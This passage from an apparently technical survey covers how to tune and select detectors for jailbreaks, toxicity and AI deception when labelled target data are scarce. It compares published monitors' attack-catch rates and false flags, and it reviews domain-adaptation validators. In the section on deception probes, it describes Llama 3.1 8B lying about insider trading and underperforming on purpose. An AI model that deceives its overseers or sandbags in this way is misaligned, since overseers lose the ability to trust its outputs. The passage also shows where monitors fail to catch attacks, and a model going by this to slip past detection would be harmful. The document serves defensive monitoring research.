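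Crude synthetic cases are sometimes good enough to set one or two numbers. On Liang and colleagues' other network, ODIN missed 27.9% of resized Tiny ImageNet pictures when tuned on random noise, against 25.5% when tuned on pictures of the same kind. A detector that learns from synthetic cases is more likely to go wrong, because it may learn the writer's style. If a model wrote all the harmful examples and people wrote all the harmless ones, a classifier could separate them perfectly without learning anything about harm, much as Shafaei and colleagues' classifier learned to separate two datasets. Having the same model write both kinds removes that shortcut. The developer can also train a classifier to tell synthetic harmless prompts from real ones. If the classifier can easily do so, results on the synthetic set deserve little trust.

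Zhang and colleagues used synthetic cases to extend their detector to images. They used Stable Diffusion, an image generator, to illustrate harmful requests from a public list, producing 300 harmful text-image pairs for the detector's reference set. The detector's average AUROC on three sets of image-based attacks was 0.94 for one model and 0.92 for another. A shared style could have helped on the two test sets that also contained Stable Diffusion images, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because the detector did best on the third set, which consists of pictures of text.

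Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Typical*, object that synthetic outliers still require someone to anticipate the threats. They are right about new attacks, since a model that writes variants of known attacks will mostly produce attacks of the same kinds. The objection is weaker for harmless cases, where the developer often knows what kinds of question to expect and only lacks examples.

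### Public chat logs

Logs of real conversations are the obvious stand-in for harmless traffic, because real users write in ways that neither a benchmark author nor a model would produce. As described earlier, Anthropic used WildChat to roughly predict its refusal rate. Zhang and colleagues used ToxicChat, a log of requests that people sent to a public chatbot, labeled for toxicity. They used the non-toxic requests as harmless test cases and took the harmless examples in their detector's reference set from other sources.

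The labels matter because a public log also contains harmful requests. In a hypothetical log of 100,000 conversations, 200 are harmful, and a monitor scores every harmful conversation higher than any harmless one. A developer who treats the whole log as harmless and sets the threshold to flag 0.1% of it will flag 100 conversations. All 100 are harmful, so the monitor misses the other 100 harmful conversations, and the developer believes its false-positive rate is 0.1% when it is zero. Reading the few hundred highest-scoring conversations and removing the harmful ones before setting the threshold would fix this.

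Logs also reflect the people who used a particular chatbot, so a threshold that works for them may fail for another product's users. For example, a log from a free public demo probably contains few of the long documents that a law firm would upload.

### Harmless prompts that sound dangerous

Some harmless requests contain the same words as harmful ones. A baker may ask how to make a bomb-shaped cake, or a shopkeeper may ask which shoplifting tricks to look out for. OR-Bench is a large collection of such prompts, made to test whether AI models refuse too much.

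Zhang and colleagues used OR-Bench to test seven existing detectors. They used 200 examples from Dolly, a public set of written instructions, to set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 5% of ordinary prompts. They then measured how many OR-Bench prompts each detector flagged and how many jailbreaks of one automated type it caught. They also added OR-Bench prompts, labelled harmless, to each detector's training data, set the thresholds the same way, and repeated the test.

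| Detector | What it examines | Ordinary prompts flagged | OR-Bench prompts flagged, before → after | Attacks caught, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradCuff | Gradients | 5% | 12% → 8% | 90% → 85% |
| GradSafe | Gradients | 4% | 9% → 8% | 71% → 67% |
| HSF | Activations in the last layer | 5% | 32% → 27% | 38% → 23% |
| HiddenDetect | Resemblance of activations to those of a refusal | 5% | 6% → 4% | 83% → 80% |
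| SaP | Activations in one layer | 4% | 3% → 1% | 73% → 41% |
| SelfDefend | The verdict of a second language model | 4% | 55% → 26% | 99% → 99% |
| SmoothLLM | Answers to altered copies of the prompt | 6% | 4% → 2% | 95% → 81% |

These differences did not appear on ordinary prompts, where all seven detectors flagged 4% to 6%. On OR-Bench, SelfDefend flagged more than half of the prompts and SaP flagged only 3%. SelfDefend also caught the most attacks, so a developer with only Dolly and a set of attacks to test on would probably have chosen it.

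Training on the alarming prompts reduced false flags for all seven detectors, but six of them then caught fewer attacks. SaP lost the most detection, with its TPR falling 32 points while its false flags fell 2 points. Such prompts are therefore safer to use for testing than for training, at least until the developer has checked how training on them affects the TPR.

The "after" figures may also overstate the detectors' performance, because the training and test prompts came from the same benchmark. The same concern applies to Zhang and colleagues' own detector, MTK, which tracks how a prompt's nearest neighbours in a reference set change from layer to layer of the language model. MTK flagged 2% of the OR-Bench prompts and caught 95% of the attacks, but 200 of the 800 harmless prompts in its reference set came from OR-Bench. Zhang and colleagues attribute these results more to MTK's representation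 than to its data, and the comparison partly supports this, since the retrained detectors had also seen OR-Bench prompts. A test on alarming prompts from another source would be more convincing. Their image test has the same overlap, because the harmless but alarming images in the reference set and in the test came from a single benchmark.

### Modelling only what is safe

When good stand-ins for attacks are hard to find, a developer might model only safe text. Ganguly and colleagues built a detector, T3, from about 40,000 harmless prompts and no harmful ones. Three language encoders turn each prompt into a list of numbers, so that prompts with similar meanings lie close together. For each encoder, T3 computes four statistics about a prompt's surroundings, such as how many safe prompts have it in their immediate neighbourhood. A statistical model fitted to these twelve values for safe text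 then scores how unusual a new prompt is. About 1,000 safe prompts were enough for an AUROC of roughly 0.9.

T3 was trained only on general English text, but its reported AUROC was above 0.99 for requests that break rules about computer code or human resources. On toxic prompts, one version scored between 0.977 and 0.982 in each of 14 languages. Ganguly and colleagues conclude that harmful content has a similar geometric signature in every language, and that a single model could enforce one standard worldwide.

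Their tests do not establish this, because the harmless test prompts always came from their own general collection. T3 had to separate toxic Japanese from harmless general prompts, and forbidden requests about human resources from everyday instructions. A detector that flagged all Japanese text, or every question about employees, could have scored just as well. This is a serious possibility because, in another experiment that treated mathematics problems as the safe text, nearly all the methods they tried could pick out harmless questions about cooking or literature. To show transfer to Japanese, the test needs harmless Japanese prompts.

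Ganguly and colleagues also report each FPR at the threshold that catches 95% of that benchmark's harmful prompts, and a developer who has no such prompts cannot find that threshold. Some of their comparisons are too generous to T3. For OffensEval, a collection of offensive posts, they report an FPR of 2.0% against 75.2% for "the best baseline", but their own results include 51.7% for Perspective API, a commercial toxicity detector. T3's lead is still large there, but on another collection, Civil Comments, Perspective API had the lower FPR, 14.1% against 17.2%.

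T3 does much worse when harmful prompts resemble ordinary ones. Its AUROC was between 0.58 and 0.73 on two such benchmarks, XSTest and BeaverTails. On a set of paired chatbot answers, one preferred by people and one rejected, neither T3 nor any other method did much better than chance. Ganguly and colleagues attribute this to the data, because the preferred answers, which served as the safe text, contained a lot of profanity. That cannot explain the XSTest and BeaverTails results, for which T3 used its usual curated text.

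Modelling safe text removes the need for stand-in attacks, but the developer still needs stand-in harmless traffic. That traffic now has to cover everything legitimate users might write, because the model tends to classify anything missing from it as dangerous.

### A procedure for combining stand-ins

No single stand-in in these experiments was reliable, but their weaknesses differ, so a developer can use several and see where they disagree.

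1. **Collect dissimilar sets.** For harmful cases, these could be several families of known attacks and some synthetic ones. For harmless cases, they could be a public chat log, prompts with alarming words, and ordinary questions in each language and subject that the product will serve. Ten sets from one source may count for less than three from different sources.
2. **Lock one family away before tuning anything.** It should share no source with the other sets. This is easy to get wrong: Zhang and colleagues built their test attacks from a public list of harmful requests, AdvBench, that also supplied part of their detector's reference set. It is worth locking away one source of harmless prompts too.
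3. **Tune on the rest, leaving out one set at a time.** If the best threshold hardly moves, the choice of stand-in matters little, at least among the sets at hand. If it moves a lot, the developer has learned how uncertain the threshold is, and an average would hide this.
4. **Run the final test once.** A developer who changes the mechanism after seeing the result has started to tune on the locked family, and needs a new one for the next test.
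5. **Report the worst result beside the mean, with FPR and TPR separate.** On Wang and colleagues' dental images, Generalised ODIN had a mean AUROC of 0.62 over the four groups of left-out tissues. For the worst group it was 0.50, no better than a coin toss.

The last step can change which mechanism a developer picks. In this invented example, both monitors have the same FPR on every harmless set:

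| Invented example: attacks caught | Family 1 | Family 2 | Family 3 | Locked family | Mean | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor A | 96% | 94% | 91% | 43% | 81% | 43% |
| Monitor B | 84% | 80% | 78% | 70% | 78% | 70% |

Monitor A scores higher on average and on every family that the developer tuned on. Monitor B is the better choice for someone who expects new attacks, although it could still score below 70% on a future attack.

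## Choosing a detector without labels from the target conditions

Most projects have far more than two candidates. Xiong, Gallée and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Practical Algorithm Selection for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in Medical Imaging*, had to choose among models that look for Alzheimer's disease in brain scans or pneumonia in chest X-rays. They had nine training algorithms for each task, tried three settings of each, and saved 50 snapshots per training run, which makes 1,350 candidates. A hospital with labelled scans of its own could simply test them all. Without labels, it has to rank them some other way, and the usual procedure has three steps:

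1. Train the candidates, varying the algorithm, its settings and the length of training.
2. Score each candidate with a validator, a formula that ranks models without labels from the target conditions.
3. Keep the candidate with the best score.

In *Better Practices for Domain Adaptation*, Ericsson, Li and Hospedales (2023) write this as a search for the setting h that maximises d(f_h, D). Here f_h is the model trained with h, d is the validator and D is the validation data. Most validators come from research on domain adaptation, which trains a model on both labelled source data and unlabelled target data.

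The score can be far from the true error as long as the best candidate gets the best score. *Three New Validators and a Large-Scale Benchmark Ranking for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2022) describes a hypothetical validator that ranks every model correctly except one with 0% accuracy, which it ranks first. Although this ranking is almost perfect, anyone who uses it to choose a model will deploy the one with 0% accuracy.

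The impossibility argument about the slang term applies to validators too, so each of them depends on an assumption about the target conditions.

Published accuracies can be a poor guide to what this procedure achieves. Ericsson and colleagues point out that many researchers picked their settings using the target test labels. Others reported fixed settings without explaining how they chose them. In *Towards Accurate Model Selection in Deep Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, You, Wang and colleagues (2019) suspect that these researchers tuned on one task with target labels and reused the settings on the other tasks.

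| Validator | What it needs | Which candidate it picks |
|---|---|---|
| Source validation | Source labels | Lowest error on held-out source data |
| Leave-one-domain-out | Source labels from several domains | Lowest average error on domains left out of training |
| Importance-weighted validation, DEV | Source labels, target inputs | Lowest source error after reweighting |
| Reverse validation | Source labels, target inputs, a second model for each setting | Lowest source error after a round trip through the target data |
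| Entropy | Target inputs | Most confident predictions |
| Nuclear norm | Target inputs | Most confident and varied predictions |
| Soft neighbourhood density | Target inputs | Most tightly grouped predictions |
| EnsV | Target inputs, several candidates | Closest match to the candidates' average prediction |

### Source validation and held-out domains

Before launch there may be no target inputs at all, in which case only the methods in the first two rows of the table can be used. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) studies both methods on source data from several domains, such as photographs, paintings and clip art of the same objects.

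Source validation means setting aside part of each source domain, such as a fifth, pooling these parts, and choosing the model with the highest accuracy on the pool. This takes almost no extra work, but it assumes that the target data resemble the source data. *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* (Kay, Van Horn and colleagues, 2025) concludes from earlier studies that the method is not reliable in general. In some of those studies, accuracy on new data rose with accuracy on familiar data, but in others the two were unrelated or one rose as the other fell.

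Leave-one-domain-out validation applies the leave-one-out procedure described earlier to whole domains. The developer compares settings by their average error on the left-out domains, then retrains the best one on all the domains. In an invented example, a company has labelled chats from tutoring, programming and customer service, and wants a monitor for a legal assistant. Setting X has an error of 3% on the pooled validation data, but 20%, 14% and 17% on the left-out domains. Setting Y has an error of 5% on the pooled data, and 9%, 8% and 10% on the left-out domains. The developer would choose X using source validation, but would choose Y using leave-one-domain-out validation because its average error on the left-out domains is 9%, compared with 17% for X.

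This method assumes that the target domain is drawn from the same population as the training domains. That may be reasonable if the target is another ordinary product, but not if it involves an attacker who studies the monitor. The method also requires a lot of training, since 20 settings and three domains take 60 runs before the final one.

Using a single labelled validation domain takes less work. You et al. describe how the organisers of VisDA, a contest in which models learn from computer-generated images and must recognise real ones, came to use one. The organisers could not publish the test labels, and the source labels were of limited use because the two kinds of image differ so much, so they released a labelled validation set that differed from both. Ericsson et al. object that the best settings for a validation domain may not be the best for the target.

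Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz consider an algorithm incomplete until it comes with a rule for choosing its settings. They argue that choosing settings is a learning problem at least as hard as fitting the model.

### Picking the parts of a deception probe that should transfer

A developer without target data can also limit what the detector learns from. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (Yoo and Skapars, 2026) does this with a probe that detects deceptive answers from the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model. The source data were 59 honest and 172 deceptive answers from role-playing scenarios. The target data came from three other situations. In two, the model plays a trader who has used inside information and may lie about it, and in the third it is instructed to underperform on purpose.

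The ordinary probe transferred badly to deliberate underperformance, with an AUROC of 0.606. A probe trained on labelled answers from that situation reached 0.869 using a compressed version of the same activations. The activations therefore contained the necessary information, but training on the source data had led the ordinary probe to rely on the wrong parts of them.

Yoo and Skapars tried to find the right parts without target data:

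1. They split the source activations into principal components, which are independent directions of variation, and kept the 100 that account for the most variation.
2. For each component, they found the eight source examples with the highest values and the eight with the lowest.
3. They asked a judge, the language model GPT-5-mini, to describe the contrast between the two groups and rate from 1 to 10 how useful it would be for detecting deception elsewhere. The instructions called for low ratings when the contrast was mainly about wording or the particular task.
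4. They ran the rating twice. No component scored above 6, and they kept the 19 that scored 6 both times.
5. They trained a new probe on those 19 components with the source labels.

One of the components that scored 6 separates answers that deny or deflect from answers that give details. A component that separates talk of illness and leave from talk of projects scored 3 because it seemed specific to the role-playing scenarios.

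For comparison, the researchers ran a search that adds one component at a time, always the one that most improves AUROC on the target. This search needs target labels, so it only indicates what a perfect choice might achieve. It chose the illness component for two of the three targets, although the judge had rated that component poorly. The judge gave its top rating to three of the five components that the search chose for more than one target. The judge's selection still beat the ordinary probe. On one of the trading tasks, its AUROC was 0.881 against the probe's 0.706, but on deliberate underperformance it was only 0.662 against 0.606.

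The procedure used some information from other domains. Yoo and Skapars read activations from layer 15 because an earlier study had found that probes on that layer transferred best. A developer with a new model would also have to choose the layer.

### Choosing among several detectors for each input

A developer can also keep several detectors and decide for each input which to trust. *DSDE* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) does this with seven image classifiers and requires only familiar images to set up. Each classifier gives an image a score, which is low if the image looks unfamiliar. *DSDE* converts the score to a p-value, the share of familiar validation images that score at or below it.

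Flagging an image whenever any p-value is below 5% would cause too many false alarms. If the seven detectors made their mistakes independently, they would together flag about 30% of familiar images. A standard correction demands smaller p-values, but it assumes that the image could look familiar to all seven, which makes it too strict when several find the image strange. DSDE estimates how many do:

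1. Sort the m p-values from lowest to highest, p(1) to p(m).
2. Find where the sorted list turns upwards. This is the position i, in the first half of the list, with the largest value of (p(2i) − 2p(i)) / i^β, where β is a constant between ½ and 1. Call the p-value at that position λ.
3. Estimate π₀, the share of detectors to which the image looks familiar, as the share of p-values above λ divided by 1 − λ. The reasoning is that p-values for a familiar image are spread evenly between 0 and 1, while those for an unfamiliar one are mostly near 0.
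4. Find the largest k for which π₀ × m × p(k) / k is at most the false-positive budget. If there is one, flag the image and credit the k detectors with the lowest p-values. Otherwise, accept the image.

In an invented example, the p-values are 0.012, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.8, and the budget is 5%. With π₀ fixed at 1, as in the standard correction, the lowest value in step 4 is 0.07, so the image passes. DSDE puts the turn at the third p-value, so λ is 0.03. Four of the seven p-values are higher, which gives π₀ = (4/7) / 0.97, or about 0.59. The value at k = 4 is then 0.041, and DSDE flags the image.

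Seven p-values are very few for estimating a proportion. Networks trained on the same images also tend to make the same mistakes, so agreement among four may be little more evidence than the result from one. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate can cause more false alarms on familiar images. The p-values also depend on the validation images, so if a hospital buys a new camera, every detector may score ordinary pictures as unfamiliar.

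### Importance weighting

When a developer has target inputs but no labels, source errors become more informative, because some source examples resemble the target inputs more than others. Let p(x) and q(x) be the shares of input x in the source and target data, and let ℓ(x) be a model's error rate on x. Then

target error = Σ q(x) ℓ(x) = Σ p(x) × [q(x) / p(x)] × ℓ(x).

The right-hand side averages the errors over the source data, multiplying each by the importance weight w(x) = q(x)/p(x). The derivation assumes covariate shift and needs source data that cover every target input, because otherwise the formula divides by zero.

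In an invented example, 80% of source prompts are short and 20% are long, while 20% of target prompts are short and 80% are long. A short prompt gets a weight of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, and a long one gets 0.8/0.2 = 4.

| Invented example | Error on short prompts | Error on long prompts | Source error | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 5% | 30% | 10% | 25% |
| Model B | 10% | 15% | 11% | 14% |

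On 100 source prompts, model A is wrong on 4 of the 80 short ones and 6 of the 20 long ones, while model B is wrong on 8 short and 3 long. A would be chosen by source validation because its error is 10% and B's is 11%. Weighting each short prompt by 0.25 and each long one by 4 gives A an error of (4 × 0.25 + 6 × 4) / 100 = 25% and B an error of (8 × 0.25 + 3 × 4) / 100 = 14%, so A will make nearly twice as many mistakes after launch.

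The weighted figure is less precise, because it depends mostly on 20 long prompts. One more mistake on a long prompt adds four percentage points. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted examples that would be about as informative:

(Σ w)² / Σ w² = 100² / (80 × 0.25² + 20 × 4²) = 10,000 / 325 ≈ 31.

The standard error of A's weighted error is about 9.5 percentage points, compared with 3 points for its ordinary source error. Weighting loses more precision when the two conditions differ more. If long prompts made up 1% of the source data and 99% of the target data, 10,000 source prompts would have an effective sample size of about 102.

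Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller (2007), in *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation*, brought these weights into model selection. *Direct importance estimation for covariate shift adaptation* defends the weights against some critics who thought a complex enough model would make them unnecessary. It argues that the model's complexity still has to be chosen, and that ordinary cross-validation is heavily biased under covariate shift.

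### Deep Embedded Validation

Real inputs don't come in two neat groups, so the developer has to estimate the weights. You and colleagues note that the earlier method fitted a normal distribution to the inputs, which works poorly for images. Their own method, Deep Embedded Validation (DEV), uses a classifier instead:

1. Split the source data into a training set and a validation set, and train the candidate.
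2. Run the source and target inputs through the candidate and record its internal features.
3. Train a small domain classifier to tell the features of source training examples from those of target examples. Let M be the probability it gives to "source".
4. Weight each source validation example by (n_source / n_target) × (1 − M) / M, where the n's are the sizes of the two sets that trained the classifier.
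5. Average the weighted losses, apply the correction described below, and keep the candidate with the lowest result.

If the source and target sets of invented prompts are the same size, 20 of every 100 long prompts come from the source. A good domain classifier therefore gives each long prompt an M of 0.2, and the weight is 0.8/0.2 = 4, as before.

The correction in step 5 is a control variate, a quantity with a known average that helps to cancel sampling noise. The true average of the weights is always 1. If the weights in a particular sample average more than 1, the sample has too many target-like examples, and the weighted error is probably off as well. DEV therefore computes

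mean(L) + η × (mean(W) − 1), with η = −Cov(L, W) / Var(W),

where W contains the weights and L the weighted losses. Suppose a sample of 400 prompts happens to contain 100 long ones instead of the expected 80, and model A makes mistakes at its usual rates. Its weighted error comes out at 30.9% instead of 25%. The weights average 1.1875 and η is −0.317, so the correction subtracts 5.9 points and restores the 25%. It cannot remove the noise that comes from which individual prompts the model gets wrong. The minus sign in η is easy to lose, and Musgrave and colleagues print the formula without it. The correction would then raise the estimate to 36.9%.

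You and colleagues measure similarity on the candidate's features because raw images from two sources may hardly overlap, which makes the weights very large. Adaptation brings the features closer together. But their estimate is then guaranteed to be unbiased only if the right answer depends on the features in the same way in both conditions, and covariate shift in the inputs does not ensure this. A candidate that ignores the slang term from the earlier example produces similar features for this year's and last year's messages. Its weights are all close to 1, so DEV returns roughly its source error, whether the term means stolen cards or a game.

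Musgrave and colleagues also warn that DEV's η can become very large when the weights hardly vary. Their variant, DEVN, divides the weights by the largest one, then shifts them to average 1. In the invented example, weights of 0.25 and 4 become 0.81 and 1.75, and the effective sample size rises from 31 to 88. The weighted errors become 13.8% for A and 11.8% for B. These no longer estimate the target error, but B's is still lower.

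### Reverse validation

Reverse validation replaces the weights with a round trip. *PAC-Bayes and Domain Adaptation* (2017) credits the principle to a 2010 paper by Zhong and colleagues, and *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015) uses it as follows:

1. Set aside 10% of the source data and 10% of the target data.
2. Train a model on the remaining source data, with labels, and the remaining target data, without labels.
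3. Let this model label the target data.
4. Train a reverse model with the same algorithm, treating the newly labelled target data as the source and the original source data, stripped of their labels, as the target.
5. Measure the reverse model's error on the source examples set aside in step 1, where the true labels are available.
6. Repeat for every setting and keep the one with the lowest error.

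A reverse model trained on the first model's labels for the target data should learn the original task if those labels are accurate, but it learns nothing useful if they are random.

The final error can be low even when some of the first model's labels for the target messages are wrong. Adaptation can match a group of target messages with the wrong group of source messages, and the reverse model can make the same mismatch in the other direction, so that the two mistakes cancel. Neural networks can also learn well from partly wrong labels. The final test also contains only source examples. In the slang example, none of them contains the new term, so the final error is very weak evidence of how well the first model handled it.

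Another drawback, as Musgrave and colleagues point out, is that the developer trains two models for every usable one. The method also compares whole training runs, so it needs a second validator to choose which snapshot within a run to keep.

### Validators that a confidently wrong model can win

Three popular validators use only the model's predictions on target inputs, which makes them cheap enough to run on every snapshot.

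Entropy measures how uncertain a model's prediction is. If p_c is the probability the model gives class c, the entropy of one prediction is −Σ p_c ln p_c. It is 0 when the model is certain and highest when every class is equally likely. The validator averages the entropy over the target inputs and picks the model with the lowest average, on the assumption that a well-adapted model's predictions will usually be confident.

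The nuclear norm also accounts for how varied the predictions are. The developer puts the predictions in a table P, with a row for each input and a column for each class, and adds up the table's singular values, which measure how far the rows extend in independent directions. This sum, ‖P‖, is large if the predictions are confident and spread over several classes.

Soft neighbourhood density looks at how the predictions group together. Saito, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Tune it the Right Way*, assume that inputs of the same class should get nearly identical predictions. They scale each prediction to length 1, let S_ij be the similarity (the dot product) of predictions i and j, and turn the similarities of each input to all the others into shares that add up to 1:

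P_ij = exp(S_ij / τ) / Σ_k exp(S_ik / τ), where k runs over all inputs except i.

With τ set to 0.05, distant inputs get almost no share. The validator computes the entropy of each input's shares, averages it over all inputs, and picks the model with the highest average. High entropy is good here because it means an input has many equally close neighbours.

None of these formulas uses true labels. In an invented example, three monitors classify 100 target messages, 20 of which are harmful. The silent monitor classifies every message as harmless with 99% confidence. The careful monitor catches 15 of the harmful messages, raises no false alarms, and gives every answer with 90% confidence. The random monitor flags half of the harmful and half of the harmless messages, always with 99% confidence.

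| Invented example | Mistakes | Entropy (lower is better) | Nuclear norm (higher is better) | Neighbourhood density (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent monitor | 20 | 0.06 | 9.9 | 4.60 |
| Careful monitor | 5 | 0.33 | 11.8 | 4.16 |
| Random monitor | 50 | 0.06 | 14.0 | 3.89 |

The careful monitor makes by far the fewest mistakes, but no validator ranks it first. Entropy ranks it last because its answers are the least confident. The nuclear norm ranks the random monitor first because that monitor's answers are confident and evenly divided. Neighbourhood density ranks the silent monitor first because identical answers form one perfect group.

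Saito and colleagues show how ordinary training can produce a confidently wrong model. They drew source points from two classes and made target points by shifting only one of them, so the other class was missing from the target. A network trained to make source and target look alike had to match some target points with the missing class. It confidently misclassified many target points, and its entropy was lower than that of a better network trained on the source data alone. A monitor trained this way can have the same problem if half of its training examples are harmful but almost none of the traffic is, because making the two look alike pushes harmless messages towards the harmful examples.

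Neighbourhood density is designed to catch bad matches between source and target data, which usually split up groups that belong together. It can fail when a model gives the same output for everything, so the recommended safeguard is to check that the model still does well on source data. That check would miss a model that separates the source examples but gives the same output for all target inputs.

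The bias toward varied predictions is an especially serious problem when harmful messages are rare. In the invented service with 100 harmful messages in a million, a perfect and fully confident monitor has a nuclear norm of 1,010. A monitor that never flags anything has 1,000, and one that flags half the messages at random has 1,414.

### Agreement among the candidates

All the validators so far score each candidate by itself. Hu, Luo and colleagues, in *Towards Reliable Model Selection for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, compare the candidates with each other. Their method, EnsV, averages the predicted probabilities of all m candidates and takes the most likely class as a reference answer:

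reference(x) = the class c with the highest value of (1/m) Σ p_c(x; model i).

It then picks the candidate that agrees with the reference on the most target inputs. The idea is that candidates make different mistakes, and averaging cancels out many of them.

Hu and colleagues support this with a short proof. If y is the right answer, the log loss of a prediction is −ln p_y. Because this function is convex, the log loss of the averaged prediction is lower than the average log loss of the candidates, provided that they differ, and therefore lower than the worst candidate's log loss. They describe EnsV as certified to avoid the worst model, but the proof covers the averaged prediction, and the developer deploys the single candidate that agrees with it most often. If two of three monitors miss a new attack, the average will probably miss it too, and EnsV will choose one of those two. Hu and colleagues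 acknowledge that EnsV is weak when most of the candidates are poor, when the pool contains just one good and one poor model, and when the candidates are nearly equal.

EnsV also has trouble when harm is rare. Suppose the random monitor in the example flags 7 of the 15 messages that the careful monitor flags. The averaged prediction is then harmful for only those 7 messages. The silent monitor agrees with that prediction on 93 messages, the careful monitor on 92, and the random monitor on 57. EnsV avoids the random monitor but picks the silent one, which never flags anything.

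Xiong and colleagues measure agreement separately for each class and then average the classes. The silent monitor agrees with the same reference on all of the harmless messages and none of the harmful ones, so it scores 50%. The careful monitor scores 96% and ranks higher.

They also build the reference differently. Within each training algorithm, they take the snapshot that each validator ranks highest, and the reference is the average prediction of these snapshots. A snapshot ranked highest by several validators counts several times. They keep the algorithms separate because a validator may otherwise select mostly models that were trained to improve the same quantity it measures. For example, Musgrave and colleagues took the nuclear norm validator from an algorithm that trains models to increase the nuclear norm, so a high score for one of those models may only mean that the training worked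 as designed.

Disagreement between candidates is also useful if the developer can get a few target labels. Kay and colleagues first use the candidates' average predictions as provisional labels. They then repeatedly ask an expert to label the case that should help most in identifying the best model. In more than half of their 26 test tasks, fewer than 25 expert labels were enough to find a model within one percentage point of the best. However, their method ranks models by accuracy, which is the wrong measure for rare harms, and they leave other measures to future work.

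## How well label-free selection has worked

Researchers still need target labels to test a validator. They hide a public dataset's labels while the validator ranks the candidates, then use the labels to measure the accuracy of its top choice. They call selection with the labels the oracle, and the difference in accuracy between the oracle's choice and the validator's choice the selection gap.

### Published gains that depended on target labels

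For years, many researchers reported oracle results, from models chosen using target labels, for methods that were supposed to work without those labels. Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2021), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, examined 49 papers from leading conferences and the official code for 35 of them. In 33 of the 35, the code used some or all of the target labels to choose models. Six teams wrote that they had used DEV, importance weighting or reverse validation, but five had used target labels and the sixth had used entropy.

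The real gains were also smaller than the published ones. Papers from 2021 reported an average lead of up to 15.7 points over DANN, a common baseline, on tasks from Office-31, a set of pictures of office objects. When Musgrave and colleagues retrained the algorithms with equal tuning and used the oracle to select models for all of them, none beat DANN by more than 5.6 points on any Office-31 task.

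They then selected without labels, using three validators: DEV, soft neighbourhood density, and a score that rewards confident and varied predictions. Across 1.36 million measurements, none of them tracked accuracy well, and neighbourhood density even seemed to rise as accuracy fell. Poor selection reduced accuracy by far more than the algorithms differed from one another, so for a developer without target labels, the choice of validator probably matters more than the choice of algorithm. These results are much worse than those of You and colleagues, who had found that DEV's choices came close to the oracle's.

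Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz studied the case where developers have no target inputs. They trained 45,900 networks, using nine algorithms and seven image datasets, and compared source validation, leave-one-domain-out validation and the oracle. With each method, no algorithm beat ordinary training by more than one point on average. Ordinary training averaged 67.0% accuracy with source validation, 63.8% with leave-one-domain-out validation and 68.9% with the oracle. The two-point gap between source validation and the oracle may be an underestimate, because they checked the target labels only 20 times per algorithm for the oracle and did not use them to choose when to stop training.

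Leave-one-domain-out did badly mainly because of Colored MNIST, an artificial two-class task in which a digit's colour is associated with the right label in some domains and the wrong one in another. Its accuracy there was 34.2%, worse than chance, against 52.0% for source validation. On the other six datasets, the two methods differed by only 0.8 points on average. IRM, an algorithm designed to ignore clues that change between domains, reached 70.2% on Colored MNIST with the oracle but only 51.8% with source validation and 36.3% with leave-one-domain-out, so good settings existed that neither method found.

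### Which validators did best

In 2022, Musgrave and colleagues ranked eight validators, in 35 variants, on a million snapshots from ten algorithms and 31 image tasks, and neighbourhood density came last. The three most accurate pairings of algorithm and validator used a new validator, ClassAMI, which groups inputs by their internal features and checks how well the groups match the model's predictions. These pairings had selection gaps of 2.3 to 2.7 points. The nuclear norm was best for one other algorithm, with a gap of 1.7 points, and source validation was best for the remaining six, with gaps of 3.3 to 6.3 points.

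Source validation did well in this ranking, but on DomainNet, which contains photographs, paintings, clip art and sketches of the same kinds of object, it almost always chose the unadapted model. DANN raised average accuracy there from 50.3% to 57.2% when the oracle chose the snapshot, but the whole gain disappeared when source validation chose it.

Musgrave and colleagues left one task out when they chose the best validator for each algorithm, because its results were unusual. The omission makes the task informative, because a developer also has to pick a validator before seeing results on the target. The source data are plain handwritten digits, and the target digits have coloured backgrounds. The unadapted model was right 57.6% of the time. DANN reached 92.2% with the oracle but stayed at 57.6% with source validation. An algorithm that did well with ClassAMI on the other datasets fell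 to 22.0% on this one, far below the unadapted model.

Ericsson and colleagues tested 15 validators on six algorithms and 21 image tasks, for a total of about 25,000 snapshots. V-measure, which also compares groups of inputs with the model's predictions, had the best average rank. Models selected with it had an average accuracy of 66.3%, compared with 65.6% for source validation, 34.5% for neighbourhood density and 69.9% for the oracle. With the best algorithm, V-measure achieved about 70% of the oracle's improvement over the unadapted model. The leading validators worked better on target inputs that the researchers had kept out of training, which leaves less training data but requires no labels.

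The same study found much worse failures when the algorithms had to adapt a finished model without access to the source data. On Office-Home, which has 65 kinds of everyday object, the unadapted model was always one of the candidates and scored 56.5%. The models selected using V-measure averaged 61.3%, but for one algorithm, four other validators selected models that were right less than 2% of the time, about the same as guessing.

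In another experiment, where the model adapted separately to each batch of test images, success on artificial changes was a poor guide to success on harder ones. One algorithm gained about 13 points with most validators on small pictures with added noise, pixelation or fog. On Office-Home, every validator's choice was worse than the unadapted model.

In the newest large comparison, *How Far from Clinical Deployment?*, Xiong, Gallée and colleagues (2026) trained over 80,000 medical-imaging models with ten algorithms and applied 13 validators in 11 scenarios, such as moving from one collection of chest X-rays to another. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on patients with and without the disease. The best candidates averaged 84.5%, close to the 87.5% of models trained on labelled target data. No validator did well in every scenario, and even the best one in each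 chose models that trailed the oracle by 6.4 points on average and by up to 10.6. A hospital should expect a larger gap, because the researchers used target labels to identify the best validator.

| Study | Candidates | Label-free methods compared | Best label-free method | Gap to selection with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz | 45,900 networks | 2 | Source validation | About 2 points |
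| Musgrave and colleagues, 2021 | 1.36 million measurements | 3 | None tracked accuracy well | Larger than the differences between algorithms |
| Musgrave and colleagues, 2022 | 1,000,000 snapshots | 8, in 35 variants | ClassAMI in the top three combinations; source validation for six algorithms | 1.7 to 6.3 points |
| Ericsson and colleagues | About 25,000 snapshots | 15 | V-measure | 3.6 points |
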